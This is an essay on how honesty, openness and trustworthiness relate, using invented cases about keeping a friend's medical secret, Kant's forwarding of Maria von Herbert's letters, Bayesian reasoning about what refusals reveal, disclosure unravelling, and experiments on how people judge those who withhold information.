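I suspect that people who disagree about whether a trustworthy friend may lie for you are often using different readings of "trustworthy". Someone who wants a loyal friend means the second, while an employer choosing a treasurer may mean the first.

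Hawley's definition of trust fits the three-place relation. According to the Metapsychology review, she thinks that trusting someone to do something means believing that the person has a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. If they have no such commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. In *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, Hawley imagines trusting a colleague to remind her when a meeting is and feeling cross when the colleague doesn't. She thinks the mistake would be her own, since the colleague had no obligation to remind her.

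Annette Baier, whose work started much of the recent philosophical discussion of trust, also treats trust as something between particular people, but for a different reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Baier thinks that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill towards you, not just on their doing what you want out of fear or by accident. This makes you vulnerable to the limits of that goodwill. Ben relies on Ana's goodwill towards him, and that goodwill leads her to lie. If Cara is relying on Ana's goodwill towards her, Cara has reached one of its limits.

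Hawley rejects this emphasis on goodwill. She imagines an honourable person who dislikes her and campaigns to have her imprisoned for heinous crimes she did commit. She can't rely on this person for help, but she has no reason to distrust someone so straightforward. Conversely, we should distrust a person who lies and cheats to get what she wants, even if she bears nobody any ill will. If Hawley is right, Ana's fondness for Cara and her guilt about lying make no difference to how trustworthy she is towards Cara.

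Jones's account is more lenient, since it allows a trustworthy person to let someone down for an excusing reason. So Ana could perhaps lie to Cara and remain trustworthy even towards her, provided that she gave real weight to Cara's dependence on her and that her promise to Ben excuses the lie. If so, trustworthiness towards everyone may not rule out every lie. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient would still not be trustworthy towards everyone, because they don't give much weight to anyone's dependence on them.

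People also trust strangers. Stohr (2023), in *Truth telling Transparency and Organisational Trust*, reports that Baier also compares trust to the air, which we notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted. Stohr borrows Trudy Govier's term "scatter trust" for the trust we extend to strangers in daily life. A woman who asks Ana the way to the station relies on her without knowing anything about her goodwill, and probably without having thought about it. Ana can let this woman down too, by deliberately sending her the wrong way.

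Ben has also learned from the lie that Ana is willing to deceive a friend and does it well, so he may wonder whether she would deceive him for somebody else. His worry is reasonable, and it may explain why we hesitate to call any liar trustworthy. But a worry about what Ana would do doesn't prove that she has failed him. If she would never lie to Ben, he can rely on her, even if he can't be sure of it.

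Trustworthiness depends on the task as well as the person. Suppose Greg looks after Ben's garden while Ben is in hospital. He waters everything on time, but he falsely tells Ben that he once played professional football. Ben can rely on Greg for the garden but not for stories about his youth, so trustworthiness at a task doesn't require honesty about everything, even towards one person. It usually does require honesty about some things. If the pump breaks and Greg says it is working, Ben can no longer rely on him for the garden either, because Ben needs accurate reports to decide what to do.

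### Whether an honest person keeps promises

The other claim is that honesty is enough for trustworthiness. Ana's truthful disclosure of Ben's illness already refuted this under the working definitions, but the claim would seem more plausible if honesty included keeping promises. Miller thinks it does. According to the Oxford Pastorate's *The Virtue of Honesty*, he recognizes five aspects of honesty: truthfulness, respect for property, fair play, fidelity to promises and forthrightness.

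It is hard to see how fidelity to promises fits with Miller's idea that honesty means not distorting the facts as one sees them. Someone who makes a promise she never means to keep misrepresents her intentions, but it is much harder to find a distortion when someone promises sincerely and breaks the promise later. Suppose that on Monday Ana promises to drive Ben to the hospital on Friday. On Thursday evening she decides to go to the beach instead, and on Friday she goes. If she distorted a fact, we should be able to say which fact it was and when she distorted it.

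On Monday she told Ben that she would be there, and she both intended and believed that she would. Her statement turned out to be false, but she was not distorting the facts as she saw them, any more than a forecaster who sincerely predicts sunshine on a day when it rains.

By Thursday evening, Ana knows that Ben has a false belief about Friday because of what she told him. If she keeps quiet so that he won't complain, she is misleading him by omission. If she instead calls him and says, "I know I promised, and I have no excuse, but I'm going to the beach," she is still breaking her promise, but she isn't misleading him.

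Dougherty points out that acts which aren't statements can still express things. When a cashier hands a customer some change, for instance, she normally expresses that this is the amount he is due. Breaking a promise can arguably distort a fact in the same way, as when a borrower behaves as if the loan had been a gift. Ana's absence on Friday might similarly express that she owes Ben nothing, which she knows to be false. But this account doesn't fit if she has rung Ben, because she has told him plainly that she owes him the lift.

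Philosophical theories of promising give little support to the idea that the wrong of breaking a promise lies in a distortion. Liberman (2020) describes T. M. Scanlon's view that breaking a promise is wrong because it violates expectations that one has raised in the other person. Expectations are a kind of belief, so this view is closer to honesty than David Owens's, but Ana raised Ben's expectations in good faith and violated them only later. Owens holds that a promise directly changes what we are obliged to do, because we intentionally communicate that we are changing it. If so, Ana would have wronged Ben even if he had always doubted that she would come, and so had no false belief about Friday.

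The philosopher Robert Roberts accounts for promises better. The Oxford Pastorate reports that he reduces Miller's five aspects to truthfulness and justice, where justice means giving people what they deserve. Ana owes Ben a lift, so she fails in justice by going to the beach, whether or not she also fails in truthfulness. We can call both truthfulness and justice "honesty", as people often do when they speak of an honest tradesman. But in the working sense of the word, Ana's phone call is honest, and her trip to the beach is untrustworthy even though it needn't deceive anyone.

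Fried treats a lie as a kind of broken promise, which makes truthfulness part of promise-keeping. On Miller's list, a broken promise is a kind of dishonesty, so promise-keeping is part of honesty instead. Someone who accepted both views would find it hard to describe anyone as honest but untrustworthy, or the reverse, unless incompetence was to blame.

### Honest people who are often wrong

The plainest reason why honesty isn't enough for trustworthiness is that an honest person can be incompetent. Suppose Eli likes to help people at the railway station by telling them which trains stop where. He always says what he believes, but he is right only about seven times in ten. If a traveller needs five answers from him, each with an independent 70% chance of being right, all five will be right only about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Although Eli is perfectly honest, a timetable would be more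 reliable.

Hawley has people like Eli in mind when she contrasts liars and bullshitters with "terribly nice" people who overestimate how much they know. Both groups are untrustworthy as sources of information. Faulkner's *Testimony and Trust* sets out a view that separates their faults in much the same way. On this view, we need supporting reasons to believe what people tell us, because testimony is too often biased, dishonest or of doubtful competence. Even if everyone stopped lying, we would still have to worry about bias and ignorance.

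Whether Eli breaks any commitments depends on what he promises when he speaks. If he promises only not to lie, he keeps his word to every traveller he misdirects. If he promises to say what is true, as Hawley thinks, he breaks his word three times in ten. Ross seems to agree with Hawley in a later passage, where he says that when we tell the truth, we think it our duty to produce a true view in someone else's mind. Eli often fails to produce one, although he never lies.

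Ross uses a similar argument about promises to act. If I promise to return a book to a friend, he says, I keep the promise only if the book arrives, not merely by trying to get it there. I have done my duty if I pack it carelessly and it arrives, but not if I pack it carefully and a thief steals it, in which case I must send another copy. I would deserve more praise for the careful packing, but Ross thinks that is separate from whether I did my duty. His conclusion, though it may seem harsh, explains why we want people who make us promises to be competent as well as well-intentioned.

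Dougherty's argument about ideal honesty might seem to bring honesty back into line with this. He thinks an act is honest only if the person intends to express the truth. If a kind of thing necessarily has an aim, its best instances achieve that aim. Beliefs aim at the truth, for example, so ideal beliefs are true. In the same way, he argues, ideal honest acts express the truth, not just what the speaker believes.

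A natural objection is that honest people aim to say what they believe, not what is true. Dougherty replies that these aims go together. Someone who tells you that his friend Frida is innocent means to tell you a truth about her, whereas if he says only that he *believes* she is innocent, he means to tell you a truth about his own beliefs. Dougherty adds that we care about honesty largely because we want to find out about the world, not only about what other people think of it.

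Dougherty extends the argument from acts to people. An ideally honest person reliably expresses the truth, at the right time and about the right things, so she must have found the truth and keep finding it. Eli falls short of this ideal, but Dougherty doesn't conclude that he is dishonest. He distinguishes being *completely* honest, or as honest as one's present abilities allow, from being *ideally* honest. He compares a person who avoids buying unhealthy food by staying out of the shop with one who can go in and resist it. Both are completely self-controlled, but only the second is ideally so. Similarly, Eli may be completely honest, though a new timetable would bring him closer to the ideal.

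If Dougherty is right, an ideally honest person is a reliable informant, so ideal honesty supplies the competence that trustworthiness in speech requires. But the claim we are testing concerns ordinary honesty, which Eli has. Eli's errors also may not be failures of honesty even by the highest standard. If giving him a timetable would be enough to improve him, it seems more natural to say that he lacked knowledge. Dougherty can answer that ideal honesty requires other things besides true beliefs, but this doesn't explain why true beliefs should be required for honesty rather than for being a good informant.

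A perfect informant can still be unreliable in other matters. Ana might never say anything false and still forget to collect Ben from the hospital. Dougherty confines his argument to honesty in communication, though he believes its main claim also applies to things like keeping promises and giving correct change. If it does, and if these count as honesty, an ideally honest person would presumably succeed in keeping her promises, not just try to. That comes close to trustworthiness, but only if honesty is defined broadly and considered in its ideal form.

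### Caution about making promises

We can avoid breaking promises by keeping the ones we make or by making fewer. Hawley argues that the trustworthy choice is often to make fewer. A good promisor has to judge what she will be able to do before she agrees to it, and honesty alone doesn't give her this judgement. Someone who can't say no will miss deadlines even if she means well.

Ben's illness shows how this can be unfair. He is planning a project with Cara and doesn't know how well he will be in a month. If he agrees to a deadline, he may miss it, but if he refuses, he may lose his part in the project, and Cara won't know why he refused. Hawley says that people in poor health or material hardship face greater obstacles to being trustworthy, and that other people don't always see the causes. Cara might see only the missed deadline and conclude that Ben is careless. He could protect himself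 without telling her he is ill by promising less, such as a draft instead of a finished report.

Such caution also has drawbacks. Hawley describes an opposing vice in people who always hedge, offer only to *try* to meet the deadline, and never volunteer information for fear of getting something wrong. She finds them incredibly annoying. She also argues that people who take on too few commitments can become bad friends, colleagues, parents or citizens. Yet if trustworthiness only requires avoiding unfulfilled commitments, these people may be very trustworthy. Eli could become like them by telling travellers nothing. He would break no promises and mislead nobody, but he would no longer be open, and the travellers who used to get a right answer from him would have to ask someone else.

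## Building an example of every combination

An act can be honest or not, open or not, and trustworthy or not, which gives eight combinations. Three of these combinations are enough to refute all six claims of containment. An act that is honest but neither open nor trustworthy refutes the claims that honesty requires openness and that honesty is enough for trustworthiness. An act that is only open refutes two more, and an act that is only trustworthy refutes the remaining two.

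The other combinations still matter, because two virtues together might guarantee a third that neither guarantees alone. People who pride themselves on their frankness often assume that they must be trustworthy because they are honest and open. To refute them, we need an act that is honest and open but untrustworthy. If all eight combinations exist, knowing whether an act has two of the virtues never settles whether it has the third.

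### A first set of examples

One writer, who had long believed in the nested picture and then gave it up, proposed an example of each combination:

| Combination | Proposed example | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Lying to hide something in order to commit fraud | Well, on any definition |
| Honest only | Keeping a friend's secret from most people but quietly telling someone who shouldn't know | Weakly, because the speaker is open with the person he tells |
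| Open only | Pouring out unfiltered thoughts about oneself without checking whether they are accurate | Badly, because carelessness isn't dishonesty and it isn't clear that the speaker breaks any commitment |
| Trustworthy only | Lying to hide an important secret | Well, if we mean trustworthy towards the person whose secret it is |
| Honest and open | Telling everybody a friend's secret | Well |
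| Honest and trustworthy | Passing on a secret only to the people its owner has approved, as a bank does with card details | Fairly well, though the speaker may be quite open with those people |
| Open and trustworthy | Talking at length and inaccurately about oneself to distract someone from a secret | Badly, for several reasons |
| All three | Tactfully telling a friend what you feel about them, when they want to know | Fairly well, though it hardly tests whether the speaker keeps commitments |

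Several of these examples are weak because they don't specify whom the person is being open with or trustworthy towards. The "open only" example, someone who rambles inaccurately about himself but believes every word, is in fact honest in the working sense. He is dishonest only if honesty also rules out misleading people by accident, which is one of several senses the writer allows. But in that sense, someone who tells everybody a friend's secret is also dishonest if he gets a detail wrong. Examples that rely on different definitions don't show that all eight combinations are possible under any single definition.

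The writer thinks the open and trustworthy but dishonest combination is probably the least common, and the example of it is the least convincing. Suppose Cara asks Ana about Ben, and Ana gives a long account of her own divorce instead. If Ana gets some dates wrong, she isn't lying. If Cara is so absorbed that she forgets her question, Ana hasn't misled her either, because forgetting a question isn't believing something false. Ana would be misleading her only if she meant Cara to conclude that there was nothing to tell about Ben.

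If Ana added "Ben's fine, by the way", she would clearly be dishonest, but it would be doubtful whether she was being open. Cara asked about Ben's health, and Ana is hiding it by talking frankly about her divorce, which Cara didn't ask about. Doing that is hardly a sign of a general readiness to share. We could still call the conversation open as a whole, but a better example would have Ana being open about the same subject she is lying about.

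### Eight things Ana could do

We can get a cleaner set of examples by keeping Ben, Cara and the secret the same and changing only what Ana says and does. In the table below, we judge how honest and how open Ana is with Cara, and how trustworthy she is with what Ben confided in her. Where Ana asks Ben for permission to tell Cara, we assume he agrees.

| What Ana does | Honest? | Open? | Trustworthy? |
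|---|---|---|---|
| Asks Ben for permission, then tells Cara everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tells Cara everything without asking Ben | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says that she never discusses other people's health | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says the same, but has left Ben's message about his treatment open on her screen, where Cara reads it | Yes | No | No |
| Asks Ben for permission, tells Cara everything, and falsely adds that she visits him every day | No | Yes | Yes |
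| Tells Cara everything without asking Ben, and falsely adds that she visits him every day | No | Yes | No |
| Tells Cara that Ben is fine, to protect his secret | No | No | Yes |
| Tells Cara that Ben is fine, then tells Ben's employer that he is ill | No | No | No |

The false story about the visits avoids the problem with the divorce example. Ana tells Cara everything she knows about Ben's illness, so she is open about what Cara asked, but she lies about the visits to make herself look good. She does exactly what Ben allowed her to do, and the lie reveals nothing he wanted kept private. One could object that when Ben gave permission, he was relying on her to tell the story accurately. That would matter if she had invented a symptom, but it is hard to see what commitment to Ben she breaks by exaggerating her own kindness.

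Dan, who exaggerates in his stories about his divorce and his boss, would be another example of this combination if he never repeated what his friends told him. Plenty of people probably exaggerate freely about themselves and keep other people's secrets.

Ana's reply that she never discusses other people's health has to be true, or she is lying. If she chatted to Cara last week about a colleague's back operation, she needs a different reply. If it is true, she can avoid answering Cara without giving her a false belief. In *Kant and Maria von Herbert*, Mahon insists that this is possible.

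The message on the screen shows why the working definition of trustworthiness includes competence. Ana doesn't deceive Cara, and she isn't being open, because she doesn't intend to share anything with her. But Ben was relying on Ana to keep his illness private, and she was careless. Someone who thinks only ill will can make a person untrustworthy could instead use a case in which Ana refuses to answer Cara and then tells Ben's employer.

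In these examples, Ana is honest or dishonest towards one person and trustworthy towards another. But one can also lie to someone and be trustworthy towards that same person. Suppose Cara has recorded a football match and says to Ana, "Don't let me find out the score before tonight, even if I beg. Lie if you have to." An hour later Cara begs, and Ana, who knows the score, says she hasn't seen it. Ana has asserted something she believes to be false, and has done what Cara was relying on her to do. If every assertion carries a promise to tell the truth, Cara has presumably released Ana from that promise in advance.

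### How the definitions change the count

All eight combinations are possible on the loose definitions, where openness only means being ready to share a lot and trustworthiness only concerns Ben, but a stricter definition of either rules out at least one.

If openness means faithful sharing, as Byerly's transparency does, an open act must be honest, which excludes the two combinations that are open and dishonest. If trustworthiness forbids deceiving anyone, a trustworthy act must also be honest, which excludes the two that are trustworthy and dishonest. Either definition alone leaves six of the eight combinations. Together they leave five, because both exclude the combination that is open and trustworthy but dishonest.

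| Combination | Loose definitions | Openness must be faithful | Trustworthiness forbids deceiving anyone | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest and open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest and trustworthy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open and trustworthy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Open only | Yes | No | Yes | No |
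| Trustworthy only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| None of the three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Trustworthiness has to forbid misleading people as well as lying to them, unless honesty itself means only not lying. Without this further commitment, the number of combinations doesn't fall to six. A rule against lying alone would still allow Ana's remark about the gym. It would also allow her to get Ben's permission, tell Cara everything, and mention that she took Ben soup on Monday, hoping Cara will assume she does this every day.

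With both restrictions in place, openness and trustworthiness each require honesty, but neither requires the other. Telling Cara everything without permission is open but untrustworthy, and refusing to discuss anyone's health is trustworthy but not open. Both acts are honest, so neither restriction affects them. We could rule out the unauthorized disclosure only by denying that betraying a confidence can count as openness.

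Openness can still be evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose we put 20 acts in each of the five remaining combinations. Of these 100 acts, 40 are trustworthy. Forty are open, and 20 of those are trustworthy. Learning that an act is open therefore raises the chance that it is trustworthy from 40% to 50%, because open acts are never dishonest. But if we already know that the act is honest, the chance is 50% whether or not it is open. Real acts aren't spread evenly, but the example shows how people could notice a connection between openness and trustworthiness even though neither contains the other.

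The stricter definitions also have a drawback. Ana can still do any of the eight things, and only the names for them change. With both restrictions in place, lying to protect Ben has none of the three virtues, and neither does lying to Cara and then informing Ben's employer. Ben would surely want a word for the difference. Someone who adopts the strict definitions can call the protective lie loyal, but they are then using "loyal" to make the distinction that "trustworthy towards a particular person" made before.

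All eight combinations remain possible even if honesty includes keeping promises, as it does in the Templeton essay, unless it also requires competence. Under this wider definition, telling Cara about Ben's illness without asking him is dishonest, but an honest act can still be untrustworthy. Ana could ask Ben over a bad phone line, mishear "I'd rather not" as "I'd rather you did", and tell Cara everything. She meant to keep her promise and was open with Cara, but she failed Ben because she didn't check what he had said.

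### Kant and Elisabeth Motherby

What people do is harder to classify when nobody has spelled out their commitments. On 11 February 1793 Kant sent Maria von Herbert's first two letters, and the one in which Erhard explained her situation, to Elisabeth Motherby, the 20-year-old daughter of his close friend Robert Motherby. In his covering note, which Langton includes in her selection, he called Herbert an "ecstatical little lady" and mentioned her "curious mental derangement". He told Elisabeth that her upbringing had been too fortunate for her to need the letters as "an example of warning", but that they might help her appreciate that good fortune.

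Kant seems to have been both open and honest with Motherby. He shared a good deal, and nothing in the note suggests she had asked for it. The letters were genuine, and we have no reason to doubt that he believed what he wrote about Herbert. Langton thinks his diagnosis was exactly wrong, because Herbert's second letter describes a lack of passion rather than an excess of it. If so, Kant was mistaken, but that doesn't make him dishonest.

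Whether Kant was untrustworthy towards Herbert depends on whether he had a commitment to her. Unlike Ben, she doesn't seem to have set any terms. In Langton's abridged selection, she never asks Kant to keep anything to himself. He was a famous stranger when she first wrote to him, and writing to a stranger doesn't normally put him under an obligation. Urbańczyk (2023), in *Dziwny obłęd umysłowy małej entuzjastki* ("The Little Enthusiast's Curious Mental Derangement"), discusses the correspondence as an early example of fan mail. Few people think that a novelist who receives a fan's life story has promised to keep it secret.

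The customs of the time don't settle the matter. In the *Introduction* to an edition of Kant's correspondence, Zweig (2010) writes that many supposedly private letters of the period were clearly meant for the reading public. Scientists and philosophers presented their work in letters, and literary feuds took place partly through personal correspondence. Zweig adds that Kant's own private letters really were private. This concerns the letters Kant wrote rather than those he received, but it suggests that he knew the difference between a private letter and one meant for publication. Herbert's letters, in which she asks for help and describes her wish to die, don't read as though she meant them for the public.

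Kant also replied to Herbert, addressing her as "my dear friend" and describing himself as a physician who would not flatter her. People expect physicians to keep confidences, and someone who offers to act as one, even a moral one, arguably accepts some of the same duties. When more than a year passed without an answer, he asked a mutual friend what effect his letter had had, and Herbert then wrote again. Zweig (2010), in *1793*, translates her as saying that Kant's kindness had encouraged her to describe the progress of her soul "without embarrassment". She was relying on the way he had treated her, and his inquiries had invited her to keep doing so.

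The case for a commitment is weak for Herbert's first letter, since Kant had offered her nothing when she wrote it, although he might have taken on a duty of discretion by answering. The case is much stronger for her second letter. Erhard's letter is different because Erhard, not Herbert, told Kant that she had "given herself" to a man who misused her trust, which was probably the most damaging fact in the bundle. If Kant broke a confidence by passing it on, the confidence was Erhard's.

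Keeping a confidence doesn't always mean telling no one. After receiving Herbert's first letter, Kant asked a friend, Ludwig Ernst Borowski, whether he should reply. Herbert could hardly have objected, because Kant was trying to help her. Sending her letters to Motherby did nothing for Herbert. Freunde Kants' *Kant and the Motherby Family* reads Kant sympathetically, as a paternal friend to a young woman he had watched grow up. This may well be right about his motives, but good intentions towards Motherby don't settle what he owed Herbert.

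On Hawley's account, we have to decide whether Kant's reply and inquiry, together with the expectations people had of private letters, amounted to a commitment. On Jones's, we have to decide whether Herbert was counting on his discretion and whether he gave that enough weight. His note to Motherby shows no sign that he gave it any. On either account, it seems more likely than not that he was untrustworthy towards Herbert in forwarding the second letter, which would make his act honest, open and untrustworthy, like Ana's unauthorized disclosure.

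If he had no commitment to her, his act is hard to classify. He broke no commitment, so he wasn't untrustworthy, but it would be odd to call him trustworthy for passing on a desperate woman's letters. The table of Ana's acts avoids this difficulty because Ana always has a commitment to Ben, which she either keeps or breaks. Where there is no commitment, it is better to say that trustworthiness doesn't apply.

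Kant could still have wronged Herbert. Langton argues that Kant used her merely as a means, because she had no chance to agree to her letters being used as a lesson for someone else. Kant also seems to have broken his own rule about keeping other people's faults to ourselves. He thought we owe people this restraint simply because they are people, so he would have owed it to Herbert even if she had never written to him.

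## Working out what a refusal to answer gives away

Ana's reply that she never discusses other people's health counted as trustworthy because it kept Ben's secret, but it does that only if Cara can't work out the secret from the reply. If Ana normally tells people that her healthy friends are fine, Cara will learn almost as much from a sudden refusal to talk about Ben as she would from an answer.

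### The arithmetic for Ana

How much Cara learns depends on how often Ana would refuse to answer if Ben were well. Suppose that before she asks, Cara thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben is ill. She also knows that Ana would know if Ben were ill, never lies, and always refuses to answer when he is ill.

Out of 1,000 occasions like this one, Ben would be ill on 100, and Ana would refuse every time. He would be well on the other 900, and if she refused on 5% of those, that would add 45 refusals. Ben is therefore ill in 100 of the 145 cases where Ana refuses, so a refusal should raise Cara's estimate that he is ill from 10% to 69%.

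This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If *q* is the chance that Ana refuses when Ben is well, then

P(ill, given a refusal) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*q*)

| How often Ana refuses when Ben is well | Refusals when he is ill | Refusals when he is well | Cara's estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 0 | 100% |
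| 5% of the time | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 20% of the time | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| 50% of the time | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| Always | 100 | 900 | 10% |

So Ana protects Ben's secret mainly by sometimes refusing to answer when he is well, since she has to refuse when he is ill. She does nothing wrong by reporting that he is well, but each report makes a later refusal more revealing. To keep Cara's estimate at 20% or below, she would have to refuse at least 44% of the time when he is well.

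Ana can't avoid this by answering only when the news is good. If she refuses half the time when Ben is well, Cara's estimate falls to zero on the 450 occasions when Ana answers and rises to 18% on the 550 when she doesn't, which averages out at 10%. Ana can keep her refusals from raising Cara's suspicions only if she also gives up the chance to allay them.

Cara's estimate of the chance that Ben is ill depends on how often she *thinks* Ana refuses. Even if Ana refuses every time, Cara will still arrive at about 69% if she believes Ana rarely does. Ana's manner matters too. If she always refuses but is twice as likely to hesitate first when Ben is ill, the hesitation alone can raise Cara's estimate from 10% to 18%, just as if Ana had answered half the time when he was well.

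Cara may also have her own reasons to suspect that Ben is ill. If he has missed two meetings and looked pale at the third, she might put the chance at 40% before she asks. A refusal would then raise her estimate to 57% if Ana refuses half the time when he is well, and leave it at 40% if she always refuses. A refusal could never lower the estimate. Only a convincing lie that he's fine would do that, so even if Ana always refuses, she protects Ben less than she could by lying well.

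Ben presumably wanted Ana to keep Cara from finding out, not merely to avoid saying the words. If Cara leaves 69% sure that he is ill, Ana has arguably failed him through lack of skill, even though she told Cara nothing. If Cara leaves 18% sure, it is harder to blame Ana. There is no obvious point between the two at which Ana starts to let him down.

### Why silence unravels

In the top row of the table, Ana never refuses to answer when Ben is well, so a refusal shows for certain that he isn't. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers how people can end up in this position without anyone forcing them to disclose anything.

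Suppose ten sellers each have one item to sell, with qualities from 1 to 10. Each seller knows the quality of her own item and can prove it for free. Buyers pay what they expect an item to be worth, so if every seller keeps quiet, each gets the average, 5.5. But the seller with a 10 would rather prove it and be paid 10, and every other seller who is above average has a similar reason to speak up. When they do, the average quality of the remaining items falls, and some of the sellers who were content to keep quiet no longer are:

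| Sellers still silent | What buyers pay for a silent seller's item | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. It needn't take five rounds, because sellers and buyers can work through the steps in their heads. Buyers end up correctly assuming that any seller who says nothing has the worst item.

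The result depends on several assumptions:

- Sellers can't lie, or buyers can check what they say.
- Disclosing costs nothing. If proving an item's quality cost 1, the process would stop with 1, 2 and 3 still silent, because the seller with a 3 would be left with 2, which she gets by saying nothing.
- Buyers know that the sellers know how good their items are. Otherwise a silent seller may simply have nothing to report.
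- Everyone agrees about which qualities are better.
- Buyers draw the sceptical conclusion from silence, and sellers expect them to.
- Every seller is free to disclose.

Much of this applies to Ana. She doesn't lie, and if Ben were well, she would lose nothing by saying so. Cara also knows that most people are glad to pass on good news about a friend, so she has reason to take Ana's silence as a sign of bad news.

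A known duty of confidentiality stops this inference, because the last assumption no longer holds. If all ten sellers had a duty to say nothing, buyers would learn nothing from their silence and would pay 5.5 for every item. This is the case in the bottom row of Ana's table.

A duty of silence has some effect even if only some people have it. Suppose there are now two sellers at each quality, and one of each pair has the duty. Buyers know this but can't tell which sellers have it. The price for a silent seller's item then settles at about 4.6, which is the average value of the items whose sellers stay silent. The ten sellers with the duty have items worth 55 in total, and the free sellers with items worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 also stay silent, so the 14 items are worth 65. The free seller with a 5 does better by disclosing, while the one with a 4 does better by staying silent, since buyers can't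 tell her from the sellers who aren't allowed to speak. The seller who has a 10 and a duty of silence gets less than half of what her item is worth.

But the duty protects a secret only if it would apply whatever the facts were. A doctor has to keep quiet about healthy patients as well as ill ones, so Cara can't infer anything about Ben's health from his doctor's refusal to discuss it. If the doctor is a cancer specialist, though, saying "I can't discuss my patients" suggests that Ben is one of them, so a careful doctor won't confirm that someone is a patient at all. Ana has a duty only because Ben had something to confide. If she truthfully tells Cara, "I promised Ben I wouldn't say", Cara will conclude that there was something to keep secret. Ana would do better to rely on a rule that she would follow whether or not Ben had confided in her, such as leaving people to share their own health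 news.

### Refusing every time

Some governments follow such a rule when they "neither confirm nor deny" something. People also call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records about it, the agency refused to confirm or deny that any existed. The method works if officials also give the same answer when they have nothing to hide.

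Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Meta-Honesty* that ordinary people can't do this consistently. Suppose he spent last night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller from federal agents, and a friend asks what he was doing. Replying "I can't confirm or deny what I was doing" gives nothing away only if he would say the same after a night watching television. And if he had to allow for every other secret he might have had, he could never answer anything. He adds that the agents wouldn't know about his policy and probably wouldn't be impressed by it.

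He accepts that the policy works for some narrow questions, such as whether a submarine is carrying nuclear weapons or whether he wrote a particular anonymous document. In cases like the fugitive, he thinks an honest person may have to lie, as part of a wider code of being open about when one would lie.

Yudkowsky is right that full consistency is out of reach, but partial consistency can do much to protect a secret that is unlikely to begin with. Suppose a friend thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that Yudkowsky was hiding a fugitive, and knows that he refuses to talk about one ordinary evening in 50. A refusal raises the friend's estimate only to about 5%. The friend will more likely suppose that he was on a date he wants to keep private. Yudkowsky says he would decline to answer in that case rather than lie, and each such refusal provides some cover for a more serious secret.

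The agents at the door are much harder to deal with. They have probably come because they already suspect him. If they start out 30% sure, and only one innocent householder in 50 would refuse to answer, his refusal makes them about 96% sure. Even being 5% sure might be enough to make them look in the attic.

Ana's rule covers only other people's health, so it is closer to the submarine than to the fugitive. But it still prevents her from telling Cara that a mutual friend's operation went well, even when everyone would be pleased to hear it. She also has to be careful with related questions. If Cara asks whether Ben is coming on a walking holiday, and Ana normally answers such questions at once but now says she couldn't possibly comment, her rule about health won't stop Cara from suspecting something. Ana could extend the rule to people's travel plans, but the same difficulty would arise with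 questions related to those, and Yudkowsky's problem begins to return on a smaller scale.

She also needs to have adopted the rule before Ben confided in her. If she adopts it afterwards, she can truthfully say she has stopped discussing people's health, but Cara may well wonder why she stopped this week.

### Whether people take silence as bad news

So far Cara has been very good at drawing conclusions, but real people may be worse at it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling result in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked both players what they believed.

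Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would behave, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions. So they seem to have withheld bad news knowingly, understanding how much they could get away with.

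If buyers are willing to pay 4 for a silent seller's item, the sellers whose items are worth 1, 2 and 3 will all keep quiet. Those items average 2, so buyers pay twice what they should, and the process stops before it reaches the end.

*Mind The (Information) Gap* reports a similar leniency among consumers. In six experiments, they failed to distinguish between information marketers had deliberately left out and information that was missing for other reasons. When they did notice that information had been withheld deliberately, they made generous guesses about what it was.

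Ana might hope that Cara will be just as generous. This seems reasonable if Ana doesn't bring up Ben's health, because Cara may not notice that anything is missing. It is riskier once Cara has asked. Cara has also known Ana for years. She has seen which questions Ana avoids and has often found out why afterwards, so she has had the kind of repeated feedback that many of the receivers in the laboratory lacked.

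### What people think of someone who won't answer

Even if Cara doesn't guess that Ben is ill, she may think less of Ana for not answering. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on how people judge those who withhold information about themselves. *Clinton's critical mistake in handling her email release* (Akpan, 2016) describes several of them.

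In one experiment, 178 people played employers choosing between two job applicants. One applicant admitted to getting an F, and the other declined to answer the question about grades. An F is the worst possible grade, so the applicant who declined couldn't have done worse and might have done better. Even so, 89% of participants chose the one who admitted to the F. They thought both had probably failed, but that the one who wouldn't answer was less trustworthy.

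Unravelling can't explain this result. Buyers who assume the worst about a silent seller should pay her as much as a seller who has proved that her item is the worst. The participants apparently drew two conclusions from the refusal, one about the grade and one about the kind of person who would refuse. The Harvard Gazette's (2016) report on the research adds that people still preferred those who had confessed even after learning that the withheld information was less unpleasant.

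The preference was weaker in a dating experiment with 126 participants. There, 64% preferred someone who admitted to not normally telling partners about a sexually transmitted disease over someone who declined to answer. Across the comparisons that Akpan reports, people chose the person who revealed something bad about 80% of the time. John and colleagues found that withholding information counted against people even when the information was flattering, in this case that they had donated blood.

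People don't seem to expect a refusal to answer to give much away. When 103 participants imagined that they had smoked marijuana and were filling in a job application that asked about drug use, 70% chose not to answer. A similar number of people playing employers preferred an applicant who answered "yes" to one who didn't answer.

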